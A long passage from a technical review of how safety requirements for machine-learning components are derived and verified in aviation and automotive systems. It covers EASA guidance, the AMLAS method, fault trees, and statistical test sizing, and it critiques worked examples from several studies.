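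Cima and colleagues feed the failure cases found during learning verification into this assessment. The measure of failure has to match the failure being assessed. Suppose the network misses a visible aircraft in 10% of images, and the tracker needs to detect it in at least one of five. If the misses are independent, the system misses the aircraft in only 1 encounter in 100,000. But the five images show the same aircraft against nearly the same sky. If a bright cloud hides it from the network in all five images in 1% of encounters, the system misses at least 1 in 100, a thousand times as many. A per-image accuracy requirement would not reveal this difference, so the requirement and the test data both need to cover whole encounters.

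Even a good figure for encounters holds only in conditions like those of the test. Cima and colleagues therefore call it an essential prerequisite that the inputs fit the distribution identified during development. A monitor has to check this during operation, but monitors miss some inputs that don't fit. Suppose 2% of flying time falls outside the tested conditions, perhaps at dusk or in haze, and the monitor recognises 90% of it. For the remaining 0.2% of flying time, the system relies on a network whose error rate nobody knows. A cautious assessor would assume that the network always fails during that time, so more testing in the conditions already covered could not bring the assessed failure rate below 0.2%. Only a better monitor, test data from a wider range of conditions or another means of detecting aircraft could reduce it further.

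The assessment then has to divide responsibility between the network and the parts around it. In aircraft, each part gets a development assurance level, from A for parts whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those whose failure has no effect on safety. Air traffic systems use software assurance levels for a similar purpose. The second project examined how to assign levels to a neural network and the other components, based on the failure conditions the network contributes to. If a conventional program can reliably catch the network's dangerous errors, more of the assurance requirements can be placed on that program, which engineers know how to verify.

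A provider making a safety support assessment would do most of the same work but start from its service specification. For the weather company, the top-level failure might be that more than 4% of forecasts are off by more than ten knots. The company would also need test data that match this measure, a monitor for unfamiliar weather, and an allowance for what the monitor misses.

EASA published its objectives before anyone had settled how to meet many of them. The 2024 paper leaves its expected means of compliance to be completed from research, certification projects and industry standards. One of the research projects, Machine Learning Application Approval, dealt with generalisation, data completeness and robustness, the properties that most of the evidence of compliance depends on.

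### How much evidence EASA wants

EASA wants the effort to match the safety risk and how far people rely on the system. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the latest draft requires the full trustworthiness analysis for every application, while the depth of the other three building blocks varies. This makes sense because developers can't know how much evidence they need until they have analysed what could go wrong.

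The role left to people determines a system's AI level. The table's descriptions are EASA's, slightly shortened, and the examples are invented.

| AI level | What the system does | Example with wind forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Sorts old weather records overnight |
| 1 | Supports people in getting information, analysing it or deciding | Gives a controller a forecast to use in spacing arrivals |
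| 2 | Makes decisions or takes actions automatically while people oversee it | Sets the spacing while a controller watches and can overrule it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Sets the spacing with no controller watching |

The same wind model could be part of a Level 1 or a Level 2 system, depending on what the air traffic services provider builds around it. The weather company may not know which, so it has another reason to ask its users, who also determine how critical its software is.

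A higher AI level does not necessarily mean a greater risk, because it reflects who could prevent a failure. The assurance level reflects the failure's possible consequences. For example, a Level 1 system that gives a pilot the wrong height near the ground may be far more dangerous than a Level 3 system that moves luggage carts around an empty hangar.

People are also a less dependable safeguard than the levels might suggest. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because operators may trust a system too much or too little. The weather company sends 144 forecasts a day, and a forecaster who has approved 4,000 good ones in a row will probably examine the next one less closely than the first. If the safety support case relies on the forecaster to catch wrong forecasts, it needs evidence of how many they catch, for example from tests with deliberately inserted errors.

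EASA takes a similar approach to learned tools that organisations use in their work. Suppose the developers of the climb and descent module use a learned tool to remove faulty radar tracks from the training data. The tool may need no formal qualification if an engineer independently checks every decision. If the engineer checks only one in a hundred, the developers are relying on the tool, and EASA wants them to qualify it to a level that matches the risk.

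The latest draft also contains a more controversial idea. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, an EASA board could lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. If a traffic detector would prevent ten collisions and cause one, delaying it for years of extra assurance work could lead to more deaths. But those estimates rely on evidence about the detector, and a lower assurance level means less of that evidence. The reduction is easiest to defend when the benefit has been measured independently, for instance by running the detector on real flights without letting it affect them.

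### When nobody can explain an output

EASA doesn't require a full explanation of how a model reaches each output. In its 2021 paper, EASA lists the "residual risk" of an opaque model as one of the challenges. The building block on safety risk mitigation deals with the risk that remains after the other building blocks are applied.

Cima and colleagues found that authors and research fields use "explainability" in conflicting ways. The 2024 paper separates two needs. Engineers and accident investigators need to know what the model received and which inputs mattered. A controller needs something that helps with the next decision, such as "wind forecast unreliable, six stations missing". A list of half a million internal numbers would not meet either need.

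Methods for explaining a model can reveal mistakes in its training. If a traffic detector reacts to the horizon instead of the aircraft, engineers may be able to see this by covering parts of the image. But these methods usually show what influenced one output, so they can't establish that the model will behave well on untested inputs.

Developers can reduce the remaining risk with ordinary engineering around the model. Krastev's plausibility check and fixed performance table, for example, work whether or not anyone understands the model's errors. The guidance devotes little space to such measures. In the 2024 paper, the chapter on safety risk mitigation takes up about two pages, against nearly 40 on learning assurance, though the chapter on safety assessment, at about 11 pages, covers related ground. By contrast, most of the protection in Krastev's case came from the software around the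 module. A provider that followed the guidance's emphasis could end up with excellent records of its training data and a poor fallback.

### Which texts bind and which only guide

In October 2026, most of the texts about learned components in aviation have no binding force.

| Text | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2017/373, including ATM/ANS.OR.C.005 | In force | Binding on providers, with no separate rules for learned components |
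| Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation 2024/1689) | In force since August 2024, applies in phases | Binding, but reaches aviation largely through changes to aviation rules |
| EASA's concept papers of 2021 and 2024 | Published | Guidance |
| Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper | Draft, comments due by 12 August 2026 | Guidance once final |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, awaiting EASA's responses to comments in September 2026 | None yet |
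| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | None yet |

EASA describes the 2024 concept paper as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, but says the agency may refer to the material in individual certification projects. A manufacturer seeking approval would then have to address it.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft for public comment. EASA presents it as a response to the Artificial Intelligence Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA would at first limit how critical such systems can be, and would not allow safety-related systems to continue learning in service.

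The ban on continuous learning fits the safety support case well, because the case covers only known versions of the components. The weather company could still retrain its model, but it would have to treat the retrained model as a change and test it before using it.

The proposal sets out only a general framework. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA lists Regulation 2017/373 and the 2023 rules on air traffic equipment among the texts this work may affect. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and the second had not yet appeared in September. Until it does, an air traffic provider must work out for itself how learning assurance fits into a safety support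 case.

In June 2026 EASA (2026) released its newest concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, which goes further ahead of the rules by adding Level 3 systems and two more techniques. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results, and symbolic AI draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge. Neither fits neatly into the data steps of the W-shaped process. A system that learns by trial and error in a simulator has no fixed set of labelled examples to check, so developers would need requirements on the simulator instead.

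### The industry standard and the United States

The detailed methods may come from industry. EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, and its American counterpart SAE International set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee's main product will be a standard for developing aircraft and air traffic equipment that uses machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

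Work on the standard, ED-324, has taken longer than planned. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides by SAE International and EUROCAE for a meeting of the FAA, the American aviation regulator, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and the document on use cases have a target of June 2027, so the first users may have to apply the standard without worked examples.

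EUROCAE describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which could mislead someone writing requirements. Training often involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. But once training stops, an ordinary neural network computes its output by fixed arithmetic. Developers can therefore require the installed model to return the same climb rate for the same flight every time, apart from small rounding differences between computers. That requirement can't extend to a retrained model, which may disagree with the old one on some flights.

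American researchers have met the same obstacles. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, evaluates current methods for verifying and validating learned systems. It describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence. If both regulators accept a joint standard, a manufacturer could write its requirements and collect its evidence once for both markets, though the standard would not remove that uncertainty.

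## Turning a system requirement into requirements on data and models, 2018 to 2026

"Do not miss a hazard" is a meaningful requirement for a whole system. A car's engineers can decide which hazards count, how far away the car must detect them, and how to divide the work between sensors, software and brakes. But a team training a model cannot tell from it which images to collect, which errors to reduce, or when a test has failed. EASA's guidance lists the kinds of requirement a learned component needs, but someone still has to derive each one from the system's requirement. Engineers call the documented link between the two traceability.

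The word "pedestrian" shows why this is hard. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railway SNCF and other organisations, starts from a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. "Person" would include them, but the dictionary defines "person" as "human", which is no easier to express in pixels. Any definition outside mathematics has this weakness, but it matters most where the gap between the concept and the data is wide.

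Delseny and colleagues conclude that the training data must count as part of the specification and therefore be correct, complete and consistent. If the training images contain no wheelchair users, the specification in effect excludes them, although nobody decided to exclude them.

### An early attempt to adapt the car standard

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, assessed whether each process requirement in the software part of ISO 26262 could apply to a learned component. The standard lists 83 software methods, such as code inspections and types of test. About half of the verification and testing methods would still work if engineers had no specification but could read the implementation. If they had a specification but could not read the model, 97% of the testing methods would still work, but only 26% of the verification methods would.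 These figures weight methods by how strongly the standard recommends them and do not measure how many faults each method finds.

One proposal is that a team should first establish whether it needs machine learning. Under this proposal, engineers should write an ordinary program if they can specify the safety requirement completely. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" passes this test because distance sensors and signal processing can meet it, but "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" does not. If the car only needs to avoid collisions, the obstacle requirement can replace the pedestrian one.

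Where learning is necessary, Salay and Czarnecki propose writing the safety requirement as the strongest partial specification the engineers can find, plus a set of requirements on the data. A partial specification might state that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, or that moving an image one pixel to the right must not change the answer. A tester can check the second rule by shifting 10,000 images and counting the answers that change. Such rules apply to every possible image, which no set of examples can cover, but they leave most of the task to the data. The height rule, for example, cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a dustbin.

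### From a stop sign to a training set

The best-known method for deriving these requirements is the University of York's Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which appeared as guidance in 2021. Its six stages are scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each contributes part of the safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method using the example of a car that has to obey stop signs.

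The first stage produces requirements on the object detector that would apply whatever technology it used. The engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for example by comparison with a careful human driver. They divide that number by the number of signs the car will pass over that distance to get an acceptable chance of missing one sign. Each sign appears in many camera frames, so they work out how many correct frames the decision software needs. They also need the car's stopping distance, because the car must detect a sign early enough to stop.

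| Level | Requirement in the stop-sign example |
|---|---|
| Component | SR1: detect any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames within 80 metres |
| | SR2: report a sign that does not exist in less than 1% of frames |
| | SR3: locate signs within 1.2 metres of their true position |
| Model, performance | MLR1: reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs |
| Model, robustness | MLR2: meet MLR1 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage |

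Mean average precision combines in one score how many real signs the model finds, how many of its detections are real, and how well its boxes fit the signs. It measures fit by the overlap between the drawn box and the correct one, not in metres, so the developers must show from their images that a box with enough overlap also puts the sign within 1.2 metres.

The combined score can hide a failure. For one type of sign, the score is the area under a curve that plots the share of detections that are real against the share of signs found. A model that finds the sign in 90% of frames and never reports a false one scores 0.90. It meets MLR1 but misses twice as many frames as SR1 allows. Paterson and colleagues require a justification for the threshold, which reviewers or a simulation should check, and 0.90 would fail that check. Keeping the 95% and 1% limits as separate requirements on the model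 would be safer. Paterson and colleagues come close to this later, when they compare finished models by their missed and false detections.

The data requirements come next, under four headings:

- Relevance: the images resemble those from the car's own camera (DR1) and show only signs used on UK roads (DR2).
- Accuracy: each labelled box contains the whole stop sign, even where something hides part of it (DR3).
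- Balance: there are equally many samples of every sign in the Highway Code (DR4).
- Completeness: there are samples of each viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 (DR5).

Completeness requires a lot of data. MLR2 has four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for ambient light, obscuration and damage, which gives 1,728 combinations. Some will not occur on real roads, but if 1,000 do and the team wants 100 images of each, it needs 100,000 images of stop signs alone. DR4 then requires as many images of every other sign.

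Equal numbers are also a strange goal for safety, since confusing two wildlife warnings matters much less than missing a stop sign. Salay and Czarnecki wanted more data where the risk is higher. In the York example, the team avoids the problem by merging the rare wildlife signs into one class.

The example also shows how requirements lead to work on the data. The images come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that UK roads don't have. Too few images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. DR1 is harder to check because the images come from a different camera and only have to be "sufficiently representative". A tester would need limits on resolution, noise and colour to judge this.

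A separate team should collect the data for final verification and deliberately include hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. These data don't have to be balanced, so a safety case should not use the error rate on them as an estimate of the error rate in everyday driving.

### How the kind of hazard changes the wording

A correct output can still be unsafe, though accuracy requirements like these assume otherwise. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) give examples in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*. They classify a component's hazardous outputs by whether they are accurate and whether the developers could have expected them from what they saw during validation. They judge accuracy against the true or best possible value, and safety against a separate threshold that engineers derive from the whole system.

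The examples below are theirs, and the requirements are invented.

| Mode | Example | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A car correctly measures its distance to lane markings that are no longer in force | Where old and temporary markings are both visible, report the temporary ones |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make a lane boundary seem further away than it is | Never overestimate the distance to a boundary by more than 20 cm when sensor errors are within their stated limits |
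| Unexpected and accurate | A drone avoids an oncoming aircraft by turning left, the best move according to its training, but the rules of the air require a right turn | Block any left turn in a head-on encounter |
| Unexpected with error | A car misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background | Report "detection unreliable" when image contrast is below the tested range |

A requirement to "measure the distance to lane markings accurately" would cover only the second row, and not very well, because an error is more dangerous in one direction than in the other. More accuracy would not help with the first row, where the model needs training images from roadworks with labels that show which markings apply.

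The mode also affects which part of the system should get the requirement. Smith and colleagues suggest that developers can largely prevent the expected modes through better data, training objectives and tests. Handling the unexpected modes depends more on other parts of the system, which have to detect a dangerous output and block it or disconnect the component. For example, an ordinary program can enforce the ban on left turns regardless of how the drone learned to steer.

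A case can move from one mode to another as engineers learn. Once someone has thought of dark clothes against a dark background, developers can collect images of it, and the case becomes an expected one. The scheme is therefore most useful as prompts for requirements writers. Smith and colleagues say that their modes are not complete.

### Where the numbers stop following from each other

Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, surveyed the literature on such requirements. They don't say how they searched or how many works they reviewed, but their reference list has 53 entries. They conclude that AMLAS describes what developers should demonstrate but gives no detailed method for writing the requirements. This conclusion carries some weight because Hawkins co-created AMLAS.

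They found no generally accepted definition of robustness and few practical methods for traceability, which becomes harder each time developers retrain a model. Labelling is another problem. In one experiment they cite, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average only 81% of their labels agreed. Stop signs are easier to recognise than web page categories, but a team can't verify 95% accuracy against labels that are wrong more than 5% of the time.

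In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) tried to fill part of the gap with a complete chain of numbers. Their system keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway at 31 metres per second. A learned component finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker estimates the car's position in the lane, and a controller steers.

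They first reject a conventional requirement, that the detector shall output the lane positions it detects whenever markings are visible, because a model could meet it with wrong positions. Their template for the learned component adds a measure, a threshold, the number of frames over which it applies, a probability of failure and a level of confidence.

| Level | Requirements in the lane-centring study, shortened |
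|---|---|
| System | Keep the car within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 1 in 100 million per hour |
| Perception | Never have a sideways position error above 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row, except with a probability of 4.7 in a billion per hour |
| | Never extrapolate from earlier detections for more than 0.94 seconds |
| Learned component | Limit position errors, false detections, missed markings and long runs of frames without a detection |
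| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 |
| | Average squared position error below 0.66 metres |

Recall is the share of real markings that the model detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. The limit is 94 frames without a detection, or 0.94 seconds at 100 frames per second, during which the car travels 29 metres on old information.

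Shahbeigi and colleagues give a written reason for each requirement in a chain they present as traceable, but several of the numbers do not follow from the ones above them. The clearest example is accuracy. Their calculation allows errors in 2.7% of frames, which means an accuracy of 0.973, but they adopt 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors. They explain that they balanced the stricter figure against other safeguards and validation results, but don't show how much each contributed. The limits on recall and precision still use the 2.7%.

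The 2.7% is doubtful too. It matches a calculation in which the chance of an error starts at 2.7% and grows by 5% with each frame, giving a run of 143 errors a probability of 6 in 10 billion. But at that rate the chance of an error passes 100% at the 76th frame, which is impossible. If it were capped at 100%, the same target would allow a starting error rate of about 24%. The adopted accuracy may therefore be good enough, but the derivation doesn't show that it is.

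The limit on undetected frames has the opposite problem. The study allows up to 79.8% of frames to have no detection, which matches the assumption that frames are independent, since 0.798^94 is about 6 in 10 billion. Like the traffic detector's camera images, the frames are not independent, because one worn stretch of 30 metres could cause all 94 misses.

The position requirement loses its meaning because its units change. Squared error is measured in square metres, so an average of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres the perception system is allowed. A limit on the average also permits a long run of large errors if the rest are small.

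The chain of requirements stops at the model, because Shahbeigi and colleagues leave requirements on the dataset to future work. In practice, a training team would start with the dataset requirements.

### From missing weather stations to a test

Suppose the weather company receives reports from 50 stations. When at least 40 are working, it promises that at most 4% of its forecasts will be more than ten knots off. Winter storms sometimes cut the power to the mountain stations, so the company also specifies a degraded mode for 30 to 39 working stations, with a wider limit of 15 knots.

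| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Service in the degraded mode | Mark each forecast "reduced accuracy"; at most 4% of forecasts are more than 15 knots off |
| Ordinary program | Count the stations that have reported in the last ten minutes, add the mark when there are 30 to 39, and send the learned component a list of the missing ones |
| Learned component | With 11 to 20 stations missing, return a forecast or the code "no answer" within 30 seconds; at most 4% of the forecasts are more than 15 knots off |
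| Model, performance | Meet the 4% limit on days that are not in the training data |
| Model, robustness | Meet it separately for winds above and below 30 knots, for summer and winter, and for missing stations north and south of the main ridge |
| Data | Relevance: reports come from the types of instrument now in use |
| | Accuracy: the aircraft measurements used as the correct answers are within two knots |
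| | Completeness: all eight combinations of wind, season and side of the ridge are present |
| | Balance: each combination has at least 500 hours of data |

Without the robustness requirement, a model that is always wrong in strong winds could still meet the overall limit of 4% if such winds blow in only 3% of hours.

For one of the eight combinations, the instruction to the tester could be:

- Take 200 past winter situations with winds above 30 knots, at least 12 hours apart, from days not in the training data. Delete the reports of the 15 northern mountain stations and run the installed model. It passes if no more than three forecasts are more than 15 knots off.

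Four per cent of 200 is eight, but the test allows only three errors because a model can make unusually few errors in a small sample by chance. If the situations are independent, a model that is wrong exactly 4% of the time would make three errors or fewer in about one test in 25.

Suppose the model makes nine errors. Without the chain, the team would know only that the model had failed a test. By following the chain upwards, the tester can see that the company can't keep its promise of 15 knots when the northern stations are down in a winter storm. The company could collect more storm data, raise the minimum number of stations or promise less.

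### When the component has to report that it cannot answer

Deleting reports imitates a power cut, but not the icing that affects mountain stations in winter. A wind gauge covered in ice may keep reporting zero wind in the middle of a storm. All 50 stations are still reporting, so the program that counts them does not detect a fault, and the model may forecast a calm day. The output should be the "no answer" code instead.

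Krastev's error-code requirement would be too weak here, because a module that never detects its own mistakes would meet it. The weather company needs numbers that a tester can check:

- In 200 test cases where at least eight mountain stations report zero wind during a gale, return "no answer" at least 190 times.
- In 1,000 test cases with sound reports, return "no answer" no more than 20 times.

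Both limits are necessary, because a model that never gave a forecast would meet the first. The code must also differ from every possible wind speed, because a program that received a zero would read it as calm air. The receiving program needs its own requirement too, for example to send the last valid forecast until it is 30 minutes old and then report that no forecast is available.

The component also needs a way to detect when it should not answer. Many models give a confidence score with each answer, and Salay and Czarnecki describe a design that switches to a simpler, more cautious rule when confidence is low. In their pedestrian detection example, the car then treats anything less than 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. But they warn that one common measure of confidence becomes less reliable for rare inputs, where the fallback matters most. The weather company would do better to add a check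 that doesn't rely on the model. Large pressure differences across the Alps usually mean strong winds, so an ordinary program can compare the pressure readings with the wind gauges and force a "no answer" when they are inconsistent.

### The objection from open environments

A dataset can be complete only with respect to the conditions that somebody has listed. Critics of this approach can object that a finite list of requirements cannot cover the unlimited conditions on a road or in the atmosphere. Iced gauges are on the list only because somebody thought of them, and the 1,728 combinations in the stop-sign example don't include a lorry carrying stop signs to a building site.

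Salay and Czarnecki accept part of this. They distinguish unseen cases that resemble known ones, such as a familiar street in snow, from those that resemble nothing in the data. Developers can generate the first kind by altering existing images. For the second kind, Salay and Czarnecki suggest simulating rare events or looking for situations in which two different autopilots disagree. Both methods find more cases but cannot show that none are left. Delseny and colleagues give the statistical reason, which is that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative of the real world without knowing how often each condition occurs there.

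The usual response is to promise less. Delseny and colleagues say that developers who don't fully know the operational design domain must restrict how the model is used. Shahbeigi and colleagues would extend the domain in steps, for example from sunny weather to rain, and require the model to meet its performance limits in each part. They would leave out conditions that don't affect the model, such as air temperature in lane detection, and record the omission. This approach is easier for the weather company than for a car maker. European law requires the company to show correct behaviour only in the context it has specified, whereas a car may meet fog halfway along a motorway and be unable to get out of it at once.

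Monitoring in service is meant to catch what the list missed. Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Online monitoring checks the component against its requirements while it runs, so the system can switch to something else. Offline monitoring looks for changes that call the requirements themselves into question. They mention a tool that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Using it in practice revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed, which was that the tool could correctly classify a sample as cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. A stricter limit on classification errors would not have helped, since the classification was right. The discovery led to a review of the hazard analysis.

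This works best when errors are discovered soon and the first one is not a disaster. The weather company learns the true wind from passing aircraft within minutes, so it can count its errors and add requirements before many forecasts have gone wrong. A stop-sign detector's misses normally go unnoticed, because the car has no other record that the sign was there. Comparing detections with a map would reveal some misses, but not those of signs put up since the map was last updated.

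## From failure targets to model metrics, 2020 to 2026

Suppose a safety analysis allows the weather company one dangerously wrong wind forecast in 100,000. This is not the same as requiring the learned part to be 99.999% accurate, because an accuracy score doesn't measure how often forecasts are dangerously wrong.

The score counts every error equally, so a model with a better score can be more dangerous. For example, Model A might be more than ten knots off in 50 of 100,000 forecasts, always in light winds at night when nobody is landing. Model B might be that far off in only five, each time getting the direction of a strong wind backwards during the morning arrivals.

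The score also depends on the mix of inputs in the test. If a model is wrong in 1 of 1,000 westerly situations and 1 of 50 easterly ones, a test with equal numbers of both gives an error rate of 1.05%. Where easterlies blow 5% of the time, the same model is wrong in about 0.2% of its forecasts.

Errors also come in runs. With a new forecast every ten minutes, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 means about five wrong forecasts a year. If the errors are isolated, controllers have the wrong wind forecast for ten minutes at a time. If all five come in a row, they have it for 50 minutes, probably during a storm.

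A copied target can also be far too strict. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) lists the failure rates that engineers associate with different safety levels. The least demanding rate for aircraft is one failure in 1,000 hours. A model that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so if every image it got wrong counted as a failure, it would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to meet that rate. Lohn adds that the levels apply to whole functions, whose parts can be less reliable. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) starts from the same rate and derives a requirement that lets a network miss one image in ten.

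### From a safety objective to a miss rate

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a restricted part of an airport. A neural network looks for "No Entry" signs in images from a camera on the aircraft, and an ordinary program uses several images to decide whether a sign is really there. The pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so a failure of the alert counts as "minor". American guidance allows one such failure in 1,000 flight hours. Pai calls this kind of limit a quantitative safety objective.

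The next step is a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the failures that can cause it. The alert can fail because of the cockpit warning system, the braking controller, other hardware or the learned component. A failure in any one of these is enough, so the failure probabilities roughly add up, and each part gets a share of the total. Pai keeps most of the shares from an earlier study of the same system.

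| Level | Requirement | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Alert function | Fail at most once in 1,000 flight hours | Guidance on minor failures |
| Learned component, per flight | Miss a sign on at most 4 flights in 10,000 | Share in the fault tree |
| Learned component, per sign | Miss at most 2 signs in 10,000 | An average of two signs per flight |
| Ordinary program | Confirm a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of 12 images | Chosen together with the miss rate |
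| Network | Miss the sign in at most 10% of images | Binomial formula, with a margin |
| Test | Measure a miss rate of at most 10% | Same limit, applied to the test data |

Pai gives the 2 in 10,000 as a limit per taxi operation, which fits if the aircraft passes one sign each time it taxis.

The number of images depends on how fast the aircraft moves. At its maximum taxiing speed of 15.4 metres per second, it travels about 46 metres in the three seconds the pilot needs to react, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20 metres. The aircraft therefore needs about 66 metres to stop. The camera has to detect a sign from 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds. At ten images a second, that is enough time for 12 images.

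The program misses a sign when the network misses it in seven or more of the 12 images. If the network misses each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of missing the sign is:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), for *i* from 7 to 12

Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* images the network misses. With *p* = 0.1, the result is about 1 in 20,000. It reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124, so Pai requires 0.1 to leave a margin. The earlier study had allowed a miss rate of 0.19 and required only five detections. By the binomial formula, that design would miss 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

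A test measures the miss rate on a sample, so the true rate may be higher. To limit the difference, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of independent samples needed:

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and true rates, and δ limits the probability of a larger difference. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the margin between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001. These values give a sample size of 26,393 images, which is conservative because the inequality holds for any distribution of the data. Pai notes that other methods could justify a smaller sample, and the usual normal approximation would need about 6,800 images.

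One of Pai's ten requirements does not fit with the others. It limits the "tolerable miss ratio" to 0.187 of the images of a sign, which allows two misses in 12. A network that misses 10% of images at random would miss three or more of the 12 images for about one sign in nine. If the limit applied to every sign, it would reject a network that easily meets the safety objective.

### Where the runway calculation is fragile

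Pai assumes that the camera works, that no data are corrupted in transit, and that nothing nearby looks like a "No Entry" sign. The calculation covers only missed signs. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic, and that false detections will need their own limits.

The most important assumption is that the images are independent. Pai concedes that the 12 images of a sign are no more independent than the traffic detector's images of an aircraft, but argues that the assumption serves only to set the requirements, which developers must then verify with real image sequences.

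This defence works for the limit on missed signs, but not for the 10% limit on missed images. Suppose low sun hides 1 sign in 1,000 from the network in all 12 images, and the network misses 9.9% of the other images. Its overall miss rate is just under 10%, so it passes. But the system misses at least 10 signs in 10,000, which is five times the limit. Only a test on whole signs would reveal this, and it would have to be much larger than a test on images.

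### Fault trees and operational profiles

In the runway example, the safety analysis already existed. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes how to derive a target for a learned component from a list of hazards, and then how to estimate whether the component meets it. Its main example is an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and power cables, which it has to recognise in camera images.

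The analysts begin by asking what happens if a piece of data is late, missing or wrong, failures similar to those in EASA's list of departures from intended behaviour. If the network mistakes one object for another, for example, the vehicle may steer erratically, come too close to a cable or hit it. The analysts write out each chain of events from cause to final consequence, join the chains into a fault tree, and work backwards from a tolerable rate for the final event to a rate for each cause.

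The published tree has no probabilities, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose the operator accepts that misclassification will bring the vehicle too close to a cable on 4 missions in 10,000. Acoustic guidance normally prevents this, but fails on 1 mission in 50. The network can then misclassify an object on at most 1 mission in 50, because 1/50 × 1/50 is 4 in 10,000. If each mission involves 200 independent decisions, the network's target is about 1 error in 10,000 decisions.

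Without the acoustic guidance, the target would be 50 times stricter. But the multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Suppose a tenth of the misclassifications happen beside large steel structures that also disable the acoustic guidance. The vehicle would then come too close about six times as often as the operator accepts, although both parts meet their targets. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) similarly advise against multiplying the reliabilities of AI agents in a system without evidence that their failures are independent. They cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

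Someone also has to decide what rate is tolerable for the whole system. Dong and colleagues mention several principles from existing regulation, such as the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable ones. They would compare the underwater vehicle with human divers and remote operators, but found too little data on how often those people make mistakes.

To check the network against its target, Dong and colleagues use its operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate two numbers for each: the share of inputs that fall into the cell (Op) and the share of those that the model gets wrong (λ). The overall error rate is the weighted sum:

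λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

For the wind model, with one cell for westerlies and one for easterlies, this is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.2%.

They tried the method on artificial data with 62,500 cells. The model was wrong on 1.8% of the test points. The average error rate over all cells was 0.30%, and weighting by the profile raised it to 0.49%, because inputs were most common near the class boundary, where the model made most of its mistakes. The reported upper bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. This follows from their formula only if the column labelled "variance" holds standard deviations; if it holds variances, the bound should be about 0.88%.

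The estimate depends on seven stated assumptions. One is that the available data follow the operational profile, which Dong and colleagues say may well be false because developers often collect balanced data. Another concerns cells that contain no data, where the correct answer is unknown and the method takes a majority vote among the model's own predictions. If the model is always wrong in such a cell, the method therefore counts the cell as free of errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest asking people to label these cells.

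Camera images have far too many cells to examine them all. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image into eight numbers with a second learned model, estimate the profile from those numbers, and test a sample of cells. Their reliability estimate depends partly on how well the second model preserves what matters in the images.

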